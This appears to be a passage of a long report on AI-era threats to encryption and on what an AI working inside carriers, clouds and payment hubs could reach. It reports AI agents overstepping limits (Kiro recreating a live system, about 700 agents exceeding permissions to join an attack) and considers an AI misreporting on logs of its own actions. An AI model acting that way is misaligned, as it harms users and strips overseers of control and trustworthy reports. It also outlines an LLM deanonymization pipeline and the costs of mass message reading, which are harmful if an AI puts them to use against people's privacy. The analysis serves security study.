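Innocent people also change their behavior when they think they may be watched. Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013. The articles were legal to read, and most readers presumably had harmless reasons. If people also stop calling clinics, lawyers or hotlines because the call leaves a record, metadata becomes a less accurate account of their lives, and some of them go without help they need.

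## Whether encryption will withstand code-breaking by AI

A carrier that relays a TLS connection sees both halves of the key exchange. It can't compute the key from them because the arithmetic is too hard to reverse, but nobody has proved that reversing it must be hard. Cryptographers trust the arithmetic because people have looked for shortcuts for decades without finding one that is fast enough. In 2026 AI systems were also put to work on the search, and they have already found weaknesses in some of the mathematics.

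### The problems behind each protection

The security of RSA, which many websites use for signatures, depends on factoring being hard. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quicker than finding the two primes from 3,233. Websites use products of more than 600 digits, which no published method could factor on ordinary computers in a useful time. X25519, a very common key-exchange method, depends on elliptic curves instead. It works like Alice and Bob's exchange of 8 and 19, but with points on a curve in place of remainders.

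In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms. Nobody has built one large enough, but the prospect led NIST to publish post-quantum standards in 2024. They include ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. Both depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Attacking ML-KEM means solving equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is two whole numbers, x and y, and the public key shows that 3x + 5y is about 31 and 4x + y is about 13. If the equations were exact, school algebra would give x = 2 and y = 5. Nobody knows a fast method when each equation has a small random error, there are hundreds of unknowns, and the attacker sees only remainders after division by a fixed number. ML-KEM comes in versions with 512, 768 and 1,024 unknowns. To keep keys small,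 it generates the numbers in its equations from a repeating pattern. Cryptographers call this a structured lattice, and the pattern might give an attacker a shortcut.

AES, the usual cipher for bulk encryption, scrambles the data repeatedly under the control of the key rather than depending on a single problem of this kind. The best published attacks on the full cipher are barely faster than trying every key. A quantum computer would at best halve the effective key length, so a 256-bit key would still be as hard to guess as a 128-bit key is today. Stern (2026) lists AES-256 alongside ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the methods the NSA approves as quantum-resistant.

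| Purpose | Method | Depends on | What a hub could do if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | X25519 | Elliptic curves | Decrypt recorded connections |
| Key exchange | ML-KEM | Structured lattices | Decrypt recorded connections |
| Signatures | RSA | Factoring | Impersonate sites, forge software updates |
| Signatures | ML-DSA | Structured lattices | Impersonate sites, forge software updates |
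| Bulk encryption | AES | Resistance to decades of attacks | Read recorded connections and stored files |

### What each kind of break gives a hub

Suppose a carrier recorded someone's visit to health.example, including the handshake, and a fast attack on X25519 appeared five years later. The carrier could use the browser's half of the recorded key exchange to compute the browser's secret number, derive the key and read which page the person opened. Nobody would notice, because the carrier would be working on its own copy. With TLS 1.3, it would normally have to repeat the calculation for each connection. Some older TLS connections send the key encrypted under the server's long-term RSA key, so factoring that RSA key's modulus would let the carrier decrypt every such connection it had recorded.

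A fast attack on signatures would let the carrier forge a certificate for health.example and intercept later connections between the site and its visitors, but it would not decrypt the recording. Replacing the signature method in time would prevent this active interference. An attacker could also use the same kind of attack to forge the attestation reports that cloud customers rely on, without anyone opening a server.

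*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes an arrangement in which an RSA key encrypts a file's data key. Cloud storage that uses this arrangement has a similar weak point, because a provider that could factor the RSA key could open the file without attacking AES.

### Shorter RSA keys

In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). According to Eisele, the software factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years of computing. It was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Weis made a known method run faster, so the record doesn't reveal a new weakness in RSA.

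The work that this method needs to factor a number N grows roughly as

work ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Scaling up from RSA-896 gives the other rows of the table. They are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the formula omits smaller terms and memory requirements.

| Key length | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 |
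| 2,048 bits | 35 billion | 1 trillion |
| 3,072 bits | 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

Weis's run used the equivalent of about 1,100 processors, which would take roughly 300 days to break one 1,024-bit key. Most websites moved to 2,048-bit keys more than a decade ago, but some old equipment still uses 1,024-bit keys.

*Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November DeepMind announced more efficient ways to forge signatures for these shorter, 1,024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys. Its AI agents found them while working with cryptographers. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that one forgery takes four billion requests and that DeepMind cut the computation by a factor of 3.5. If the requests go to the device that holds the key, and it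 answers a thousand a second, the forgery takes 46 days. An outsider would probably attract attention by then, but an operator that runs the device might not. Even if the same reduction applied to a 2,048-bit key, breaking it would still take about 300 billion GPU-years.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The result that attracted the most attention in October has the least bearing on deployed ciphers. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition involves three of the variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that for some fixed c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

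OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives, apart from less important factors, as

2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, which the hypothesis had ruled out. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose algorithm also counts the solutions. Both companies supplied computer-checked proofs.

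But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Earlier algorithms needed about 2^(0.386n) steps. If the constant hidden by the O is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the new algorithm becomes faster only when n reaches about 10⁷⁸, comparable to the number of atoms in the observable universe. A different constant would change that threshold, but formulas for breaking real ciphers are far smaller.

A 3-SAT formula with something like 10,000 variables can express the search for a 128-bit AES key. Trying every key takes 2¹²⁸ steps, so the algorithm would be faster only if its exponent were below 1.3 percent of n, the number of variables. The refutation removes support from many theorems about the difficulty of other problems, but AES, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography never depended on the hypothesis.

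The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers that formed in late November, mentions new attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes them as "slightly subexponential", which means that the computation they require still grows enormously with the size of the problem. But they run on ordinary computers, so they deserve more study than the remote prospect of breaking AES by solving it as a logic puzzle.

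### Anthropic's lattice papers

On November 30 Anthropic published a different attack on structured lattices. The attack needs a quantum computer. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models produced the research, and that the company shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication.

CIRG gives the approximate cost of the attack as

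n^(poly(k) × log n)

Here n is the size of each structured block of the lattice, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) grows as some power of k. For a fixed k, this grows far more slowly as n increases than the exponential rate cryptographers had expected. But the attack gains its advantage as n grows, whereas ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and increases k to become more secure.

For the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations, but still far more than anyone can carry out. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) therefore advises people who use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a hasty change could introduce a mistake that exposes more than the attack does.

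CIRG expects the attack to improve. It now takes well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is 256 raised to a power well above 125. That exponent would have to fall below about 16 before the attack took fewer steps than trying every 128-bit key. Improvements of that size have happened before with new lines of attack, but this attack would also need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Anthropic said the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

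Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, whose equations have no repeating pattern, and three of its papers strengthened the case for them. Unstructured lattices are less efficient, so moving to them would slow connections. NIST has also chosen HQC, which depends on different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

### The weaknesses nobody has described

On December 2, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Unlike the lattice papers, these discoveries were not public for anyone to check. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies' joint statement that they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography."

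The NSA's announcement the same day was more alarming. According to the text in Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, present "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information."

The two statements are compatible. The joint statement covers only the current danger from the AI discoveries. The NSA's sentence also covers the danger from quantum computers, and its advice is mainly for the owners of military and classified networks, some of whose secrets must be kept for decades. Even if a discovery doesn't endanger today's connections, it can be a good reason to replace a system that will carry such secrets in 2035.

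The NSA also told these owners to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites use widely. The agency doesn't say in its guidance that anyone has broken or weakened those methods, and Matishak and Martin note that none had approval for national security systems. Where post-quantum methods aren't yet possible, the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The list of methods to remove shouldn't be taken as a description of the discoveries. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

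On December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and a software patch can't remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods.

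*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that the experts consulted saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. There is still no public evidence that it has. But outsiders can't estimate the resources an attack would require without knowing what the attack is, so they have to trust the two companies and the government that there is "no immediate threat".

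### Recording now and decrypting later

A carrier is well placed to exploit a future attack on key exchange, because the traffic already passes through its equipment and neither end can detect that it is being copied. To save storage, where the carrier can read the site's name, it could discard films and keep visits to clinics, banks and law firms. A visit like the earlier one to health.example takes up 1.8 megabytes, so one such visit from each of a million customers would fit on a single hard disk.

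A CDN or payment processor has less to gain from breaking encryption, because the data it handles for its customers is already readable on its servers. A messaging service already stores and forwards its users' encrypted messages and could keep copies.

A White House order in June 2026 warned that foreign actors may already be collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). The NSA's December announcement stated as fact that adversaries are doing this.

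Hybrid key exchange is the main defense. The browser sends both an X25519 value, which relies on elliptic curves, and an ML-KEM public key, which relies on lattices. The two ends then combine the secrets from both methods into one key. Someone who has recorded the traffic must break both methods to read it. The hybrid exchange adds a little over two kilobytes to the handshake.

In October 2025 Cloudflare reported that slightly more than half of the traffic people sent to its network used post-quantum key exchange. The share is probably higher now, because browsers and phones get post-quantum support through routine updates. Ryan notes that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and that Signal and iMessage use it. Cloudflare's figure excludes bots and covers only visitors' connections to Cloudflare. Cloudflare's connection to the site's own server may still use X25519 alone, and a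 carrier on that route could record the traffic.

The hybrid doesn't hide metadata, and it can leave the site's name less well protected than the page. ECH encrypts the name under a separate key, and all the ECH deployments that Hajda and colleagues measured up to February 2025 used X25519 for this. If someone broke X25519, a carrier that had recorded its customers' connections could recover the names of the sites they had visited, even where ML-KEM still protected what they read there. Breaking one shared Cloudflare key would reveal the name in every recorded connection that used it.

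### Whether replacement can keep up

Deadlines for replacing older encryption methods are moving closer. The June order requires the government's most important systems to adopt post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (Ars Technica, 2026). Google recommends 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to convert their systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined them in backing a faster move, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Several of these companies operate hubs and can upgrade a large share of the web's connections without waiting for each customer to act.

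Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly AI finds more weaknesses. The day before the government's warning, Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that he thought AI was on course to break some of the mathematics that secures the internet, and that the recent scare was only the start. Recent results lend his view some support. Between September and the start of December, AI helped to set a factoring record, made short RSA keys easier to attack, produced a new attack on structured lattices, and found the weaknesses that remain secret. Large organizations often take years to change their encryption, partly because many don't know everywhere they use it.

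Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, takes nearly the opposite view of the same events. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that attacks have always made cryptography stronger, and that AI can show designers how large their keys need to be. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, so she has a commercial interest in demand for cryptography. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and the labs' new migration dates are evidence for her argument.

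Finding a weakness early helps most with signatures. If a website replaces a weak signature method before an attacker can forge signatures with it, and browsers stop accepting the old method, the weakness does no harm. Hybrid key exchange gives new traffic similar protection. But nothing can protect a recording that a carrier made in 2022, when most connections used elliptic curves alone. If elliptic curves have a weakness that would let someone decrypt the recording, a defender who finds it first can only warn people. Goldwasser's argument is therefore much stronger for future traffic than for what hubs or spies have already stored.

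Secrecy also limits the benefit. Telling the government first gives defenders time, but the NSA intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so its interest in a working attack is not purely defensive. Companies that aren't told about the attack have to replace their systems without knowing which are most exposed.

Replacement is most likely to come too late in hardware. The NSA warns that signature methods built into chips and firmware may be difficult to change during a device's lifetime. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027. A cloud provider's existing servers may still sign attestation reports with elliptic-curve keys for years, and a practical attack on those signatures could force the provider to replace the processors.

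The replacements also depend heavily on structured lattices, in which Anthropic has just lost some confidence. If elliptic curves were broken, the security of a hybrid connection would depend on ML-KEM alone, and so on those lattices. CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards now, at the highest security level each system can support. It also wants NIST to standardize more methods with different foundations, even if they are slower, and advises companies to build systems so that they can replace one method without rebuilding the rest.

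## How far these limits constrain an AI working inside a hub

An outsider who wants a hub's data has to break in or break the encryption. An AI system that works for the hub starts inside, with an account that the hub has given it. The case for worrying about such a system rests on five premises:

1. An AI deployed at a hub can reach whatever the hub's operator can reach.
2. It can read and analyze all of that data.
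3. It can combine the data with information from elsewhere.
4. It can go beyond passive observation and change the system to get more.
5. What it learns gives a strategic advantage to the AI or to whoever directs it.

The worry doesn't depend on all five, because an AI could learn a great deal by reading data without changing anything. But if it can't access the data, the rest of the argument hardly matters.

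### What the AI's account can reach

At a well-run hub, no ordinary account can reach everything. The operator divides access into roles, which are lists of permissions, and a person or program signed in under a role can do only what its list allows. Carriers can also keep call records, locations, billing details and stored texts in separate databases with separate roles, so that an engineer who repairs antennas can't look up whom a customer called. Logs record which account made each request and when, which lets someone discover a request later but doesn't prevent it.

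An AI inside a hub can therefore read only what its role allows, which may be far less than the hub as a whole can read. The table shows how much this access varied among four systems in use by 2026, according to published descriptions.

| AI system | What it can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent | A customer's settings and logs, plus files and database entries if the customer allows it | Some settings, after a person approves |
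| Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian | Data on the state of the radio network | Network capacity and configuration |
| Airtel's spam detection | Records of calls and texts, and links in texts | Flags or blocks suspected spam |
| Stripe's coding agents | Stripe's code, but not live payment data | Code, after a person approves |

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells customers the DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in the systems they run on its cloud. The agent gets its access through roles in the customer's account, not through the access that AWS's own staff have. AWS warns that the agent does not filter out personal information when it summarizes what it finds. If a hospital's software writes patients' names into its logs, the agent can read those names.

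DevOps Agent's default permissions grew quickly. Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, lists nine versions of the agent's main policy between March 26 and July 2, and the last two added permissions without removing any. Customers can also let the agent read stored files and database entries and decrypt them with a customer-managed key, in which case the encryption does not keep the agent from reading the data.

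AWS says the agent also has built-in limits that apply even if its role allows more. A test by Takayama supports this. He gave the agent full administrator permissions and asked it to count the entries in a set of logs. The search scanned 6.25 gigabytes, but the agent wasn't allowed to save the results, so it never got the count.

In June the agent became able to make changes. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) initially permitted ten actions, including changing how databases and programs are configured. AWS calls this role a ceiling and requires an operator to approve each action, according to documentation quoted in Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*.

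At least one AI tool inside AWS has had an engineer's full permissions. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool, change a live system. Kiro deleted and recreated the system's environment, which interrupted the service for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report described in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper reported that AWS treated such tools as extensions of the engineers who used them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

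Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption. It blames a misconfigured role, and says the fault affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The two accounts differ on the cause, but in both, the tool ran under a role with too many permissions. Neither suggests that Kiro read customers' data.

In a Google Cloud survey reported in PYMNTS's *More Than Half of Telecoms Run AI Agents in Production*, 56 percent of telecom executives said their organizations had AI agents in production. Google Cloud sells such agents, and the figure doesn't measure what they can read. RAN Guardian, which Deutsche Telekom launched in November 2025, looks for upcoming public events and adjusts the mobile network nearby. *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026) reports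 that it triggered more than 100 corrective actions on its own at Christmas markets in its first month. Geelen lists monitoring, equipment, performance and coverage data for it, but no records of who called whom. Deutsche Telekom planned to release a broader system in 2026 that also covers the core network, which connects calls and keeps track of subscribers.

AT&T's agent workflows all include points where a person must approve, as well as rules on isolating and retaining data, according to Converge Digest.

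Airtel, an Indian carrier, gives its spam detection much wider access to customers' activity. The system analyzes more than 1.5 billion texts and 2.4 billion calls a day, according to *Bharti Airtel*, a case study by the carriers' trade association, GSMA. It works mostly from metadata, such as the frequency and length of calls from a number, but it also checks texts for links to known malicious sites.

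Stripe runs its coding agents on machines cut off from the internet and from live systems, according to Stripe's *Minions*. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe’s Minions Ship 1,300 PRs a Week* reports that this isolation also keeps real users' information away from the agents. Stripe can therefore let the agents work without asking a person at each step.

PCI SSC, the card industry's security council, similarly recommends that AI systems should not hold cryptographic keys or unprotected card data, or have access they don't need. They should have their own credentials, which the company can revoke. The council also advises companies to plan for an AI system becoming a "malicious insider". These recommendations are not binding, but AI systems must still meet the council's existing standards.

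The guidance would do little to hide purchases. It treats tokens as a safe way to give an AI payment data, so a company could follow it exactly and still give its fraud model the details of every purchase the company handles.

On this evidence, a single AI system usually can't reach everything the operator can. Airtel's spam detection covers a very large number of people but does one job, while the more flexible agents mostly work on settings and code. An agent's access comes closer to the operator's if the hub gives it several roles, or makes a mistake in a role, as Amazon did.

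### The cost of reading everything

Suppose a carrier with 100 million subscribers uses a language model to read all their text messages. If each subscriber sends 30 texts a day and a text averages 20 tokens, the model has to read 60 billion tokens a day. At 10 cents per million tokens, about what Google and OpenAI charged for input to small models in 2025, that costs $6,000 a day, or roughly two cents per subscriber per year. At ten times that price, it would cost about 22 cents.

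People could never have read every text the carrier handles. At five seconds per text, the carrier would need about 520,000 readers working eight hours a day.

The $6,000 doesn't include the cost of instructing the model what to look for. If the carrier sent 200 tokens of instructions with every text, the bill would rise to $66,000 a day. The carrier could avoid most of the increase by sending hundreds of texts with each set of instructions. The model's answers would also cost extra, but it would only have to list the few texts that matched.

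Calls are more expensive because a program has to transcribe them first. If the same subscribers make 250 million three-minute calls a day, and transcription costs a tenth of a cent per minute, transcribing the calls would cost $750,000 a day. Reading the transcripts, at about 675 tokens each, would add only $17,000. The total comes to about $280 million a year. A government might pay that, but a carrier would need a strong reason to.

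A carrier could also run a model on its own computers. Deutsche Telekom (2026) says it already does this for a service that summarizes business customers' calls, using Mistral Small 4, a model from the French company Mistral.

A model that can read every text cheaply may still misjudge some of them. If it wrongly flagged one text in 10,000, it would produce 300,000 false alarms a day. Airtel can tolerate errors because spam is common and the usual result is a warning. Its system flags 1.5 percent of texts and 4 percent of calls, according to GSMA (2025). At Airtel's volumes, that is about 22 million texts and 96 million calls a day. A search for people planning a robbery would have far fewer real cases to find, and a false alarm could send the police to an innocent person's home.

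False alarms are easier to remove with readable text than with metadata alone. A larger model could read the conversation around each flagged text. If that took 2,000 tokens per flag at $5 per million tokens, checking all 300,000 flags would cost $3,000. Some flags would remain unclear, because a joke about robbing a bank may look much like a plan to rob one.

It is now largely true that an AI can read everything the hub can decrypt, at least for text, but it can't read ciphertext, however much the hub spends. For example, GSMA's *Airtel* notes that fraud has also moved to messaging apps, which standard carrier defenses don't reach. It reports that Airtel responded by checking a link's domain when a customer clicks on it, even if the link came through WhatsApp. Airtel can do this without reading the message because the click creates a new connection through its network.

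### Matching people to their writing

A hub's records become more useful when someone can connect them to what people do elsewhere. Many people post under pseudonyms, and until recently identifying one of them took an investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do it automatically.

The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. A language model removed names, links and usernames from a summary of each person's posts. An AI agent then used the edited summary to search the web for the author. It named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong one in 25, and in nearly all the others it gave no answer. Its recall was 67 percent and its precision was 90 percent. Each attempt cost between $1 and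 $4.

For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues built a cheaper process with four steps:

1. A language model extracts identifying details from a person's writing, such as jobs, cities and interests.
2. Another program turns those details into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and finds the candidates with the most similar lists.
3. A language model compares the best candidates and picks one or none.
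4. The program gives each match a confidence score and drops those below a threshold.

They used this process to search for 987 people from LinkedIn among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set for 99 percent precision, it found 45 percent of them. When they skipped the third step and only compared the lists of numbers, they found 4 percent. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a model read and compare the candidates.

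The search became harder as the number of candidates grew, but only slowly. At 90 percent precision, recall fell from 68 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55 percent with 89,000. Extending the trend gives recall of about 45 percent with a million candidates and 27 percent with 100 million, though 100 million is more than a thousand times the largest number tested.

People who link their accounts to their real names may also reveal more in their posts than people who are trying to hide. To reduce this problem, the researchers split the comments of each of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, with a one-year gap between them, then tried to match the parts among 10,000 candidates. They matched about a third at 99 percent precision. But each user's two parts came from the same account, and someone who keeps a secret second account may write differently there.

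Recall depends heavily on how much people write. In a test that used only opinions about movies, recall at 90 percent precision was 3 percent for people who had mentioned one movie in both sets of posts and 48 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

One result from Lermen and colleagues is weaker than it looks. They report that they could still find about 9 percent of matches at 90 percent precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match. That would require a false-match rate of about one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 people who had no match, so the program must have made no false matches among them. By the rule of thumb applied to the chatbot experiment, the actual false-match rate could be as high as 0.06 percent, and the precision as low as 1.5 percent.

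A carrier already has its customers' names, so it would be more interested in finding the pseudonymous accounts they use. The LinkedIn experiment also went from names to pseudonymous accounts. The carrier could check a suspected match against its own logs to see whether the customer was connected to the forum whenever the account posted. Running an agent on each of 100 million subscribers would cost $100 million to $400 million, so this approach makes more sense for a list of people the carrier is already interested in.

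The AI would also need access to the outside data. An agent without an internet connection, like Stripe's, can't search the web. Hubs do bring in outside data for narrower purposes. Airtel, for example, uses lists of malicious sites from Google and Microsoft. Combining a hub's data with outside data is therefore technically plausible, and the main obstacles are permissions and the rules on using customers' data.

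### Changing the system

Control over updates, keys or attestation could give an AI access to more than its hub can passively observe, because each determines where readable data ends up and who can get it. The AI doesn't need the cryptographic weaknesses that AI systems found in 2026, which would usually be less useful.

Permission to write software therefore matters more than it first appears. Stripe's agents can't read live payment data, but the code they write will run on systems that can. According to Stripe's *Developer keynote*, more than 1,000 of their changes a week reach live systems after a person reviews and approves them. Isolating the agents' machines protects customers' data while the agents work, but after that the protection depends on how carefully people read the changes.

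Such changes can leave traces that outsiders can find in apps, key logs and attestation reports. Other traces stay inside the hub, such as the journal that AWS's DevOps Agent keeps of its actions and can't edit afterward. These are weaker protection than public traces, because only the hub's staff can check them, and the staff may not. If a carrier began keeping copies of customers' texts, nothing would change on the customers' phones, so an outsider would have no trace to find.

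Hub operators may also use AI to check the logs. PCI SSC considers log review a good use for AI, but describes a worst case in which the system keeps reporting that all is well when some areas need attention. The risk is greater if the AI is reviewing logs of its own actions or those of a copy of itself.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents exceeded their permissions in July 2026 by joining an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A hub's operator therefore can't assume that instructions will keep an agent within its role. Permissions that the agent can't change, approval by a second person and logs outside the agent's control matter more than instructions.

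### A secret merger

The information's value depends on what it leaves out. Suppose Alder, a large company, is secretly negotiating to buy Birch, a smaller one. Both use an end-to-end encrypted messaging app. Alder keeps the draft agreement and financial models on confidential machines at a cloud provider, and executives pay for their travel with tokenized cards. Everything works as designed, and none of the hubs interferes.

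| Hub | What it could learn |
|---|---|
| Carrier | The two chief executives' phones were near the same hotel on three Sundays, and both used the messaging app late on the nights before |
| Messaging service | The executives began writing to each other in October, and a group with nine members appeared a week later |
| Cloud provider | Alder rented a new confidential machine, and computers at Birch, a law firm and an investment bank connect to it |
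| Payment processor | Cards from both companies paid at the hotel on the same three Sundays |

Each row has gaps. The carrier sees both phones only if both executives are its customers. A messaging service may not record who writes to whom, and the processor sees only payments at merchants that use it. Most of these facts are also unremarkable on their own. Two executives might stay at the same hotel for a conference, and companies routinely rent cloud machines.

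Together, the hubs' records would show that two companies with little previous contact began meeting privately in October, that lawyers and bankers joined them, and that the work intensified before each meeting. A merger would be a good guess, but the companies might instead be planning a joint venture, settling a lawsuit or negotiating the sale of one factory.

The records don't show the price or the terms, such as whether Alder would pay in cash or shares and who would run the combined company. Nor do they show whether Birch's chief executive wants to sell or is using Alder to get a better offer from someone else. If the meetings stop, the talks may have failed, or the parties may have agreed and be waiting for their boards to approve the deal. The records would look the same in either case.

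The reliability of the guess depends partly on whether there was already reason to suspect the two companies. Suppose 10,000 pairs of companies are in regular contact and 20 of them are negotiating a merger. If a program flags 80 percent of the negotiating pairs and 1 percent of the rest, it will flag 16 negotiating pairs and about 100 others, so a flag would be right about 14 percent of the time. If a rumor had already made a merger between Alder and Birch 20 percent likely, a flag on that pair would raise the probability to 95 percent.

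Even if only 14 percent of the flagged pairs are real, the inferences can be valuable to someone who can act on many of them at once. Someone could buy shares in the smaller company of every flagged pair. If shares in the 16 real targets rose by 30 percent when the mergers became public and the rest didn't move, the average gain would be about 4 percent. Such trading would generally be illegal, and the broker would have a record of it.

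A rival bidder for Birch, by contrast, has one chance and needs to know how much Alder will offer. It couldn't learn this even from complete metadata from all four hubs. Likewise, someone who wants to influence the negotiation couldn't use that metadata to find out which terms are holding it up.

The example also gives the observer a combined view of the records that it may not have, because four separate companies hold them. An AI at the carrier sees only the carrier's data. Even if all four companies used the same model, its copies wouldn't share what they read unless someone connected them or they found a way to communicate. To use what it learned about the merger, an AI would also have to be able to trade, send messages or inform someone who could. The premise about strategic advantage is therefore strongest for an operator that can already combine the data and act on it, such as a government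 that can compel several hubs to hand over records.

### AI services that receive readable text

Suppose one of Alder's lawyers pastes the draft agreement into an ordinary AI chatbot and asks for a one-page summary. TLS protects the text in transit, but the lawyer has made the chatbot's server another endpoint, and the company that runs it has to process the text in readable form. That one request reveals the price and the terms, which the other four hubs together could not find out, even though none of the encryption failed.

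A company whose chatbot handles a large share of people's questions is itself a hub. Its customers give it content directly, including drafts, medical questions and complaints about colleagues, and often explain what they want and why. The company therefore learns about their intentions, which are particularly hard to infer from metadata.

Removing names from such conversations may not hide who wrote them. Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of 125 interviews in which an AI asked scientists about their work. Lermen and colleagues gave their agent profiles based on 33 transcripts in which scientists discussed past research. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct and two wrong. They checked the matches by hand and couldn't fully verify them, but even a few correct matches show that a conversation about someone's work can identify them.

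A personal agent, an AI that acts for a user across many services, can learn more than a chatbot. If Birch's chief executive gives one access to her email, calendar, files and company card account, it can read whatever she can read there. It can connect the hotel bill to the meeting and the draft agreement, even if no hub shares its records with another. If it can read her screen, it may also see her encrypted messages. If the agent's model runs on a company's ordinary servers, that company could read whatever the agent sends it.

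Carriers are starting to offer AI services of this kind. In October 2026, Deutsche Telekom began offering business customers automatic summaries of mobile calls. A customer starts the service by dialing #24 or saying "Hey Magenta", and everyone on the call hears an announcement. The carrier records and transcribes the call, has a language model summarize it, sends the summary, and then deletes the recording, transcript and summary. Deutsche Telekom says it doesn't use the data to train models. In 2027, it plans to let the content of a call directly trigger tasks, such as opening a service ticket or arranging a callback.

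The carrier could always have listened to an ordinary call, but before the AI service it had no routine reason to turn the conversation into searchable text. Deutsche Telekom also has a call assistant that runs in the network rather than in an app. RCR Wireless' *Deutsche Telekom’s OpenAI partnership has scaled from pilot to full production* (2026) describes it as able to translate live and take notes. Deutsche Telekom says the assistant doesn't store or analyze conversations unless the customer activates it. That is a reasonable safeguard, but for a spoken command to work without an app, equipment in the network must already be checking the call's audio for it. That equipment needn't store anything or recognize any other words, but the customer has to trust that it doesn't.

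Promises to delete data, or not to train on it, only limit what a company does with text after receiving it. Running the model on the user's own device prevents the company from receiving the text.

### Two views of what encryption achieves

Barnes and colleagues treat encryption as a strong limit on who can read content, as does CISA in its advice to officials after the Salt Typhoon breaches. Cheap machine reading strengthens their case. For most of history, the volume of messages protected each one, because nobody could read them all. A language model removes that protection for a few thousand dollars a day, but it still can't read an encrypted message without the key.

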